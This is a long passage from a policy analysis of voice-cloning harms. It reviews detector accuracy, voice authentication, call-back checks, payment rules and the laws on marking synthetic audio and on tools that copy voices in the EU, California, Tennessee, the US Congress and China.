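Unlearning requires more effort from the developer than from the person who objects to having their voice copied. CORTIS takes 3.5 hours on two data-centre chips for each request, so a thousand requests would take about 146 days on the same chips, and nobody has tested it with more than five. Each objector also has to supply recordings, about 20 minutes in these experiments, to a company they may not trust. They would have to repeat the request with every developer, and a criminal could still use a model from any developer that never received the request or ignored it.

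With protective noise, the speaker does the work and doesn't need any developer's cooperation. SafeSpeech takes only about 11 seconds on a data-centre chip to prepare noise for a new speaker. Covering every recording is harder. A teenager can protect her own videos, but not the ones her friends and school post. A video platform could add the noise to all uploads, though many users would object to the loss of quality.

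The owner of a recording that is already online can replace the file on her own page with a protected version, but she can't protect the copies that other people have downloaded. Xu assumes that the attacker has no clean recording, as do Zhang and colleagues, so the protection fails if one old interview is still available. Xu also assumes that the attacker can't record the victim directly, but a criminal may be able to do so by phoning her and keeping her talking for a few seconds.

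Noise also can't be updated once a recording has spread, while cloning models keep changing. It hinders cloning by the speaker herself as well as by criminals. If she later loses her speech and has only protected recordings, the noise will interfere with restoring her voice, so she should keep the clean originals somewhere private.

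## Detection, caller checks and payment checks

Some defences apply to the call or the payment, so they can be used whichever model a criminal used and whatever its developer decided. They depend on software companies, phone networks, banks and families.

### What a detector learns

A synthetic-speech detector is a classifier trained on recordings labelled real or fake to give higher scores to the fakes. Older designs look for patterns in the spectrum or the waveform. Most of the best recent ones add a small classifier to a large network that has already learned the regularities of speech from hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. Both kinds learn whatever separates the real recordings from the fake ones, which is often a trace left by the program that produced the final waveform.

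In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their company's detector on real sentences in which an AI editor had replaced one word. It flagged only 31 to 37% of them. With the same edits, it flagged all of them when the whole recording had also passed through the editor's codec, so it was responding to the codec rather than to the false word.

Turning scores into verdicts requires a threshold, τ. Raising it increases the share of fakes missed, P_miss(τ), and lowers the share of real recordings flagged, P_fa(τ). The equal error rate (EER) is the error at the threshold τ* where the two match:

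EER = P_miss(τ*) = P_fa(τ*)

An EER of 0% is perfect and 50% is no better than chance. The EER is convenient for comparing detectors, but a bank would want far fewer false alarms than a detector usually gives at the threshold where its two error rates are equal. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, tested a detector they built at Microsoft on most of ASVspoof 5, the 2024 detection challenge. Its EER was 3.8%, but it missed 33.8% of the fakes when they limited false alarms to 1%. A version with a slightly worse EER, 4.4%, missed 28.4% at the same limit.

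### Laboratory tests and real circulation

In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) tested two detectors that had done well in earlier rounds of the ASVspoof challenge and got equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The new round used more advanced fakes, and speech that thousands of people recorded on their own equipment instead of speech from about 100 people in an anechoic chamber. The best team restricted to the challenge's training data reached 8.6%, and the best team using outside data reached 2.6%.

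Detectors did even worse on recordings that had circulated in the real world. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. It reported AUC, the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real recording, which is 0.5 for guessing. Three open detectors had scored 0.99 to 1.00 on their original test data but scored only 0.43 to 0.58 on the new collection. The best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time. That figure may be too high, because when the team couldn't trace a recording to a source, it labelled the recording fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

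Those results no longer describe the best systems. Selvarajan and colleagues report an EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5. *Speech DF Arena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that combines 14 collections of recordings. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reached 1.45% on it in July, just ahead of commercial detectors from Modulate (1.59%), Resemble AI (2.10%) and Hiya (2.32%).

Detectors are still unreliable on social media clips. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven academic detectors on real and fake clips of 180 public figures, collected from seven platforms in 14 languages. The detectors had EERs of 40 to 50%. ARCAS did much better, at 11%. At its normal threshold it caught 79% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4% of the real clips. The share of fakes it caught varied by language, from 97% in Spanish to 57% in Portuguese and 23% in Russian, though the Russian figure is based on only 44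 fakes. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because ARCAS scored most of the fakes it missed as almost certainly real.

*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that most detection research has used neutral, read speech. So there is little evidence on how well detectors identify emotional cloned speech, such as a voice sobbing. There is also little evidence on how well people identify it.

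### New generators and phone lines

The table shows how a detector's EER changes when test conditions differ from its training conditions or the audio quality drops.

| Test | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, unseen generators | 0.8% on the cloning programs used in training | 24.8% on eight other systems |
| Li and colleagues, real circulation | 0.15% on a 2019 laboratory test | 49.4% on social media clips |
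| *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities*, compression | 8.3% on the original files | 25.1% at the lowest bitrate |
| Xue and colleagues, internet calls | 5.4% before the call | 13.8% after it |
| Selvarajan and colleagues, loudspeakers | 0.15% on the original audio | 16.3% after playback and re-recording |

The first row comes from Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They had only 326 clips for the harder test, so the 24.8% is rough, but the direction of the result is clear. They conclude that detectors mostly memorise patterns specific to particular generators. A contest described in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) now tests for this directly. Competing teams keep their speech systems secret from the detector builders and earn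 points for fakes that evade detection.

Compression removes detail that listeners won't miss, including many of the traces detectors use. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) measured the effect on one baseline detector, and *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found the same trend across several. Detectors can instead rely on cues that survive compression. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) used four measurements of the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. Its equal error rate varied by 3.4 percentage points across seven transmission conditions, compared with 13 for a fuller set of features. The paper proposes this method as a way to explain a detection verdict in court, not as a competitive detector.

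Detectors work better on calls when they are trained on transmitted audio. For *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent real and fake speech through Zoom, WeChat and five other services. Training on matched recordings from before and after transmission cut the equal error rate (EER) on calls from 13.8% to 6.8%.

Delgado and colleagues ran the study that most closely resembles a scam call to a bank. Eighty people role-played genuine and fraudulent calls to a call centre, using their own phones and a total of ten voice generators. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best all-round detector caught 88% of the fakes fed straight into the phone and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker. Expanding the training data with fakes that had been through a phone call helped more than using a much larger model.

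Ordinary phone compression may no longer affect the best detectors much. One detector, ARCAS, was right 99.96% of the time on ASVspoof 5 recordings compressed as they would be on an older mobile network. But it still misses fakes fairly often when they have been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. In a separate test with recent cloning systems, it caught 99.8% of the original fakes but only 58% of the re-recorded ones.

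### One cloned call in 100,000

Suppose that 1 call in 100,000 uses a cloned voice, and that a phone company runs a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate on every call. Out of 100,000 calls it flags about 1,000 genuine ones and, at best, the single clone. If π is the share of calls that are cloned, d the share of clones the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged call is a clone is

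πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

With d at 88%, that is 0.09%, or about one flagged call in 1,100. For half the warnings to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine call in 114,000. Delgado and colleagues' test had 1,143 genuine segments, far too few to measure such a low rate.

The 1 in 100,000 figure is an assumption, since nobody knows the true rate. But customers would soon learn to ignore warnings if the share of false alarms were anywhere near this high.

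A detector is much more useful when run only on a small set of risky calls, such as those asking a bank to send a large sum to a new recipient. If 1 in 1,000 of those callers uses a cloned voice, the detector raises about 11 false alarms for each clone it catches. Staff could reasonably make a dozen extra phone calls to stop one theft.

Even when a detector correctly flags a voice as synthetic, the caller may be a legitimate customer who has lost their speech and is using a restored voice. A bank that hangs up on every synthetic voice would lock out some of the people who benefit most from cloning, so it needs another way for them to prove who they are.

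Software can instead look for signs of a scam in the conversation, which could also work against human impersonators. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) tests a system that updates its estimate of scam risk during the call and makes useful predictions before the call ends. The English test used scripted dialogues and synthetic speech, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform on real calls. The paper recommends reviewing warnings, either by hand or under a set policy, instead of blocking calls automatically.

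### Voice as a password

Speaker verification has a different weakness, because a good clone is designed to match the customer's voice. The verifier in ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 5% against ordinary impostors and a much higher EER against most of the synthetic attacks.

Hong and colleagues set their verifier to admit only 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors. Clones from three open-source programs got past it 43 to 83% of the time, averaging about 61%. The team trained each program on 20 minutes of the target's speech, much more than a criminal usually has for a private person. The abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the paper describes a verifier the team trained itself, so the figures are not pass rates for any bank. The verifier used ECAPA-TDNN, the same design that Mistral used to score Voxtral's speaker similarity, so a developer who advertises a high similarity score is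 in effect advertising that its clones can pass a voice check.

Adding a detector to the verifier greatly reduces errors. Wang and colleagues scored combined systems on a weighted measure of their errors, where lower is better. The verifier alone scored 0.69, and the best challenge entry scored 0.08. That entry was tested on the challenge's attacks, but a bank's detector would have to keep up with new ones.

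OpenAI urged banks in 2024 to phase out voice authentication for account access, but there seems to be no public count of how many have done so. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes the industry as still working out how to establish trust. Hong and colleagues cite a forecast that the voice authentication market will grow from $2.87 billion in 2025 to $15.69 billion in 2032, which does not suggest that banks are abandoning it. They recommend using voice only alongside other checks. A bank could keep voice authentication for routing calls or viewing a balance, and require confirmation in its app before transferring money.

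### Calling back and code words

The simplest check is to hang up and call the relative the caller claims to be, on a number you already have. It works only if you do it in time and the relative answers.

Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes a case in which the victim checked the caller's story only after she had paid. A mother in Martinez, California, got a call in May from a man who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter crying, then kept the mother following instructions for five hours so that she would not call her daughter before wiring the money. She wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter didn't appear at the agreed place, the mother called her and learned that she had been at work all day.

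Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion, told Arshad that families should agree on a code word. This is sensible advice, but no trials seem to have tested how often people remember the word or ask for it under pressure. A code word would also have been hard to use in Martinez, because the supposed daughter spoke for a few seconds before the man cut her off. Families would need a rule for this case too, such as calling someone else if the caller refuses to let the relative answer.

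Companies can enforce such a rule more easily. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected a phishing attempt, but was reassured by a video call that the fraudsters had set up with people who looked and sounded like colleagues, and paid out about $25.6 million. A second check offers little protection if the person asking for the money chooses it, so staff need to call a number from the company's own records.

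Banks can fail in the same way. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that criminals used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram. This appears to be the transfer that Cole attributed to a law partner's cloned voice, but the headline refers to messaging, so it is unclear how much the voice contributed. Several independent call-backs would cost almost nothing compared with a payment of that size.

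### Authenticating the caller

Phone networks can check the number a call comes from. Since 2021, large US phone companies have had to support the STIR/SHAKEN system on the internet-based parts of their networks. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature stating how sure it is that the caller may use the displayed number, and the receiving company verifies the signature. This makes it harder to fake a bank's or a grandson's number, although the signature can get lost when a call passes through older equipment.

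The signature does not identify who is speaking, so a scammer who calls from a number he has legitimately rented can pass the check. The Martinez call came from an unknown number, so even a perfect system would not have exposed it. There seem to be no published figures on whether signing calls has reduced scams that use cloned voices.

Researchers are trying to authenticate the speech itself. *CallShield* (2026) proposes a way to authenticate callers over the audio channel of a live call. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a system in which the genuine caller's smartphone marks their speech and the recipient's phone checks for the mark. Because the watermark identifies genuine speech instead of synthetic speech, the system needs no cooperation from the developers of cloning models. But an unmarked call is suspicious only if the genuine caller's phone normally adds the mark, so the system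 protects few people until many have it. The paper simulates several kinds of call distortion, but the lowest high-frequency cutoff it tests is 5 kilohertz, which is above that of a traditional phone line.

### Payment delays and refunds

A delay gives the victim time to make the call that exposes the scam. In the Martinez case, holding the transfers until the evening would have been enough. The UK changed its law in October 2024 to let banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. But holds also delay some payments for genuine emergencies, and a scammer can coach the victim to give the bank an innocent explanation or to pay in cash.

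That month the UK also began requiring banks to refund most individuals tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. US rules mainly protect customers against transfers they did not authorise, so a grandmother who sends the money herself often has no right to a refund. The UK rule covers only domestic transfers, so it would not have covered money wired to Mexico.

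A refund shifts the loss from the victim to the banks without reducing what the criminal takes, but it gives both the sending and receiving banks a reason to prevent the payment. The receiving bank can help by refusing or closing the accounts that scammers use. How much refund rules have reduced losses from cloned voices is unknown.

### Giving detector builders a head start

Defenders adapt faster when they have the right examples. After Chandra and colleagues trained the three open detectors on part of their collection, accuracy on the rest rose to 82–86%, close to the best commercial result. Li and colleagues changed only the training data for one detector design, and its EER on social media clips ranged from 28% to 49%.

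These results support sharing generated speech more than publishing weights. Delgado and colleagues trained detectors partly on voices cloned with OpenAI's restricted Voice Engine, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and a university team might not have got the same access. Publishing the weights lets any researcher use the model, but criminals get it on the same day. No study seems to have measured whether detectors improve sooner after an open release than after a developer shares samples.

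Advance access could provide most of the benefit before the risk begins, and it requires only a modest amount of audio. Delgado and colleagues started with about 12,500 synthetic clips of their own and put them through automated phone calls to make about 64,000 training examples. The original clips averaged 4.4 seconds and totalled about 15 hours of speech, which a fast model can generate in minutes on one data-centre chip.

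A release plan would need to settle several things in advance:

- **The material.** The clips should cover every supported language and a range of emotions, including crying and shouting, with comparable real recordings so that detectors don't learn an irrelevant difference. The speakers should have consented.
- **Who gets it.** Chandra and colleagues offer a workable rule, since they give their collection to research institutions and people who can show that they work on detection. Companies that sell detectors shouldn't be the only ones included.
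- **The time allowed.** Hong and colleagues say that retraining can take months or years. Banks and phone companies then have to install the update, so a week's notice would achieve little.
- **The test.** Someone other than the developer should keep a separate set of clips, play them through phones and loudspeakers, and report the share caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.
- **The consequence.** The developer should say beforehand what result would delay the release. Otherwise the test has no effect on the decision.

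The advantage of advance access would fade after release, because users can fine-tune the model or process its output in ways the samples did not include. A criminal with both the weights and an open detector can also keep generating clips until one passes. Advance access is most useful for a model that sounds noticeably different from those already available, because existing detectors are least suited to it.

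## Legal duties of those who release or host voice models

Sharing samples with detector builders before a release is voluntary, but the EU, California and China now require developers or online services to mark synthetic audio. No law in force in the EU, California, Tennessee or China forbids developers from publishing the weights of a general voice-cloning model. However, Tennessee makes people liable for distributing a tool made mainly to copy somebody's voice without permission, and a bill in the US Congress would do much the same nationally.

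Most other law on fake voices applies to the people who use them. In February 2024, for instance, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. The ruling puts no duty on whoever published the speech model.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. Article 2(12) exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, but not those that Article 50 covers.

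The duty applies to all synthetic speech, whether or not it copies a real person, so withholding the voice encoder, as Kyutai did, doesn't satisfy it.

The duty was due to start for everyone on 2 August 2026. In July the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply but kept the 2 August deadline for newer ones, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to the firm's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Both deadlines have now passed, so the duty applies to older systems too. Clips already circulating before August don't need a mark, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

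Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

### Whether published weights count as a system

Under the AI Act, a model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that models on their own fall outside Article 50, although the European Commission encourages their developers to build in marking.

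Voice releases can resemble either a model or a system. Voxtral looks like a model because Mistral published it as weights and preset voices, and users run it with vLLM-Omni, which other people maintain. Chatterbox looks more like a system because it came with code that turns text into a finished, watermarked audio file. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on either kind of release.

The distinction gives developers an odd incentive to publish only the weights and leave volunteers to write the program, since they may then avoid the legal duty. A developer that supplies a convenient program with a watermark probably takes on that duty.

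The duty then falls on whoever builds an app or website around the weights. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, that company may rely on a mark the model's developer built in, but it has to demonstrate that the mark works. A company that builds a product on Chatterbox would probably need to test the PerTh watermark itself, since Resemble AI had published no systematic tests against deliberate removal.

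The Act covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", even when the product is free, so a hobbyist with no business purpose may be exempt. It also excludes systems developed solely for scientific research. A developer that calls a model research-only but publishes it under the MIT licence, which allows any use, would struggle to claim that exclusion.

The Commission's guidelines also exempt output that stays inside an organisation behind access controls, so a laboratory could generate unmarked clips to train a detector, as long as it didn't share them. Stephenson Harwood note that consumer products do not qualify. A speech device that restores a patient's voice would therefore probably have to mark everything the patient says with it.

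These guidelines are not binding law, but national authorities will use them as their main reference. The European Commission approved the text in July, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) made it applicable only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and provided them in 23 languages, with only Romanian missing.

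The marking duty does not apply to a site that only hosts someone else's model. Under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, hosts must give people a way to report illegal content and can become liable if they know about such content and leave it up.

### What the code of practice asks for

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published the final version of a voluntary code that sets out how providers can meet the marking duty (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code's main requirement is that providers mark content in several layers, for example with a watermark in the sound and a label in the file's metadata.

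Layered marks help when other people share or edit a clip, because an edit that destroys one mark may leave another. They help much less against a user who runs the model at home, because the same program usually adds all the marks and a user who can edit it can remove them together. Digitally signed metadata has a further problem, because signing needs a secret key and anyone who downloads a public model could extract a key included with it.

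Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a draft that called for developers of generative models to build in marking. Where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, the draft also allowed logs for checking later whether a system had produced a clip, but only hosted services can use that option.

A watermark built into the weights, as in P2Mark, suits open release better than one added by a removable step in the code. A regulator could argue that the state of the art now includes such watermarks, so the removable step is no longer good enough. The developer could reply that nobody has tested P2Mark against fine-tuning, and that a method from one research paper is not yet generally accepted practice. The developer's argument is stronger for now, but it will weaken if such watermarks hold up in independent tests.

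### California's thresholds

The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) was to apply from January 2026. *California AB 853* (2025) amended the act, postponing its start to 2 August 2026 and adding duties for other companies.

| Who | Threshold | Main duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of generative AI systems | Over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Put a hidden disclosure in generated audio and offer a free detector | 2 August 2026 |
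| Sites that offer source code or model weights for download | None | Do not knowingly offer a system that fails to place the required disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
| Social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search platforms | Over 2,000,000 unique monthly users | Detect standard provenance data and show it to users | 1 January 2027 |

The developer threshold probably excludes most open voice models. Even VibeVoice-Realtime's roughly 649,000 monthly downloads are below it. However, the act counts visitors and users, not downloads, and a developer can't know how many people use each downloaded copy. One copy could power an app with millions of users, and it is unclear whether they would count towards the developer's total.

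A developer above the threshold must include four things in the hidden disclosure, as far as is feasible and reasonable: its name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. A typical speech watermark is far too small for this. A 16-bit message has 65,536 possible values, but a week has 604,800 seconds, so the message couldn't even record the second within a given week when a clip was made. The act allows the disclosure to link to a web page instead, but the page could show the time only if the software reported it, and software running offline can't do that. Metadata has enough room for all four items but is easy to remove.

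The licensing rules fit open weights even less well. A developer above the threshold must require its licensees, by contract, to keep the system capable of adding the hidden disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Apache 2.0 grants an expressly irrevocable copyright licence, and neither it nor MIT requires anyone to preserve a watermark. A developer above the threshold therefore probably can't use either licence without breaking the law.

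The wording also leaves a gap. Switching the disclosure off and deleting its code both produce unmarked audio, but a system with the disclosure only switched off is arguably still "capable" of including it, unlike one with the code deleted.

### California's rule for hosting sites

From January, a site such as Hugging Face must not knowingly offer a system that "does not place disclosures pursuant to" the section on developers. This could plausibly cover only systems whose developers are above the threshold, since nobody else has to place disclosures, or it could cover any generative system without them. Under the broader reading, Hugging Face would have to stop offering many ordinary speech models, including the sort that the Efik team fine-tuned, once it knew they lacked disclosures.

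The narrow reading seems better. The section on disclosures covers only images, video and audio, so the broad reading would absurdly make text models unlawful for lacking a mark the law doesn't require. But a cautious host may not want to test this in court.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For developers and large platforms, each day of noncompliance counts as a new violation. The act doesn't apply this daily rule to hosting sites, so their liability looks smaller, though a court might still count each model as a separate violation.

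### Tools made to copy a particular person

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) took effect in July 2024. It lets people sue over unauthorised uses of their voice and sue anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice without authorisation. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) lists Tennessee among eight states with laws on AI replicas and notes that these laws vary considerably in scope.

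The federal NO FAKES bill, which has not become law, has a more detailed test. Members of both parties introduced it on 20 May 2026 (IPWatchdog, *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers*, 2026), and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

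Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a product or service would be unlawful if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its primary design is to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation.
- It has only limited commercial use apart from that.
- Its distributor, or someone working with the distributor, promotes it for that purpose.

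The wording closely follows the 1998 US ban on tools for breaking copy protection. A distributor would be liable only if it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, what the product was.

Chatterbox, a general cloning model, copies whichever voice the user supplies, so its design doesn't target a specific person, and it has many lawful commercial uses. The bill would also protect its developer from liability for replicas that users make. The developer could lose this protection by marketing the model carelessly, for example as a way to imitate a named singer who hasn't agreed.

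**A model fine-tuned on one celebrity's voice** without their consent meets the first condition and probably the second. Giving the file a neutral name wouldn't change the model's purpose, but it would make that purpose harder to prove. A mark in the training recordings, such as LambdaMark, could help the celebrity prove it.

If somebody distributes a preset of one celebrity's voice so that others can imitate that person, the preset seems to fit the bill's test about as well as a fine-tuned model does, even though the preset may take up only a few kilobytes and do nothing without a general model.

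The test is weakest when someone uses a general model for zero-shot cloning from a genuine interview, because the model passes the test and the interview is not a tool.

Tennessee's act has no separate protection for general tools, so a plaintiff could argue that copying voices is the primary function of any cloning model. The developer would answer that the model can just as easily copy voices with permission. No court seems to have ruled on this. NO FAKES would not settle the question, because it would preserve state laws on such tools that existed by 2 January 2025.

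NO FAKES would also do little about distress scams, because the bill covers replicas that someone makes available to the public, and a phone call to one person probably doesn't count. Its sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, argued that AI shouldn't give scammers "a free pass" (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026), but the bill would be more useful against fake celebrity endorsements.

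### What NO FAKES would require of hosts

A site that hosts models uploaded by users would have to remove an unlawful tool after receiving a valid notice. Sites for user uploads would also have to remove matching copies of a reported recording, but not of a reported tool, so a singer who found new copies of a model of her voice would have to report each one.

The bill is stricter on catalogues of celebrity voices. A site whose primary function is to distribute unlawful tools doesn't count as an "online service", so it can't use the protections for hosts. Weights.gg might have been excluded from those protections if it had stayed open.

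A company that is not an online service would owe at least $25,000 for each unlawful tool, and an individual at least $5,000. A host that had made no good-faith effort to comply would owe at least $750,000. Disclosing that the tool or its output was AI-generated would be no defence, even if done with the marks that the EU and California require.

The bill's consent rules could affect voice libraries. A living person's licence would be valid for at most 10 years, and only if it was signed and included a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Kyutai's donors released their voices under CC0, which allows any use with no time limit. The bill would not apply to licences signed before it became law, but a library that collected new donations on the same terms after that would probably not have valid permission in the United States.

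### China's rules and the first court rulings

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Online services that generate speech must add an audible notice or a set rhythm of tones in the cases the measures specify. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number. The measures forbid anyone to remove labels maliciously or supply tools for doing so.

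Earlier Chinese rules, from 2023, come closer to requiring a consent check. A service that lets users edit voices must prompt them to inform the person whose voice is edited and get that person's separate consent. This duty applies to public services and those who supply their technology. Separate 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. It is unclear how these rules treat a developer that only publishes weights, but a company that runs those weights as an app in China clearly has to comply.

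Courts have begun to hold makers of synthetic voices responsible in narrow circumstances. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor after a software company turned the actor's audiobook recordings into a text-to-speech voice. The company had obtained the recordings from their copyright owner, but the court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to let others synthesise the speaker's voice. The actor received 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

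In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed two voice actors' federal trademark claims against Lovo, one of the companies Consumer Reports tested, but allowed claims under New York's publicity and consumer protection laws. The actors accused Lovo of selling clones of their voices under invented names. Both cases involved companies that offered a particular person's voice. No court seems to have ruled yet against a developer for publishing a general voice cloner that somebody else misused.

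### A small developer with a removable watermark

Suppose a three-person company in Lyon publishes a general voice-cloning model on Hugging Face in December 2026. The release includes the weights, an Apache 2.0 licence and a short program that runs the model and watermarks its output. Users can turn off the watermark by changing one setting. The model gets 40,000 downloads a month, and the company's annual turnover is €400,000.

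| Rule | Does it reach the company? | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Probably, because the release includes a working program | Mark all output as robustly as is feasible |
| California, developers | Almost certainly not, at 40,000 downloads | Nothing unless the model passes a million monthly users |
| California, hosts | Not directly | Perhaps satisfy Hugging Face that the model places disclosures |
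| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Probably not | Avoid presenting the model as a way to copy people without permission |
| NO FAKES | Not law | Avoid promoting it for imitating named people, if the bill passes |
| China's labelling measures | Probably not, unless it runs a public service there | Add audible and hidden labels to that service |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act matters most. A company that supplies a switch for turning off the watermark can hardly claim to "ensure" that the output is marked, although the article doesn't mention such switches. The company should remove the switch, test the watermark against ordinary processing and publish a detector. Users could still delete the marking step from the code, but the company could argue much more convincingly that it had done what was feasible. For a company of its size, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €12,000.

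If the company published only the weights, it would probably have no marking duty. The public would then get a model with no watermark instead of one with a removable watermark, which would make careless misuse harder to trace.

If the model became popular enough to pass California's threshold, the company would need a different licence for new versions, but it could not withdraw the Apache licence from people who already had the old version.

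### The case for and against these duties

Open-source developers mainly object that marking rules burden people who obey them and barely affect criminals, who can skip the marking step or use an older model. California's revocation rule also conflicts with a basic principle of open-source licensing, that users may modify the software freely.

Takedown rules may also restrict lawful speech and research. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues that NO FAKES would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. A host that faces $750,000 in damages has a strong reason to remove a model even when the complaint is doubtful.

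The bill's sponsors added protections against wrongful removals. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, highlights a procedure for challenging removals and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. The bill also sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice. But a volunteer who wanted a model restored would have to provide a notarised signature and contact details, then wait at least 14 days. In the bill's text, the exemption covers accredited non-profit educational institutions, so an independent laboratory such as Kyutai may not qualify.

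Performers reply that they need a defendant they can find. A narrator usually can't identify the strangers who use a model of her voice, but she can find the page that offers it. NO FAKES would let her demand the uploader's identity from the host and collect a fixed minimum in damages without proving lost income. It would also make a losing defendant pay her reasonable legal fees, which matters for little-known performers who can't afford a lawyer. The American recording industry's trade group supports the bill, and its head, Mitch Glazier, said the bill would protect free expression and reduce litigation.

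This argument is convincing for models made to copy one person, because they have few legitimate uses without that person's consent. It doesn't justify similar liability for general models, which the bill deliberately protects.

Consumer groups are more concerned with fraud. After its 2025 test, Consumer Reports asked state attorneys general and the federal government to enforce existing consumer protection laws against cloning companies and consider new ones. Its strongest argument is that a company can easily check consent before making a clone, whereas a victim has to recognise the clone during a frightening call. A law could require every hosted service to make that check, but this might push some criminals towards open models, where the check can't be enforced.
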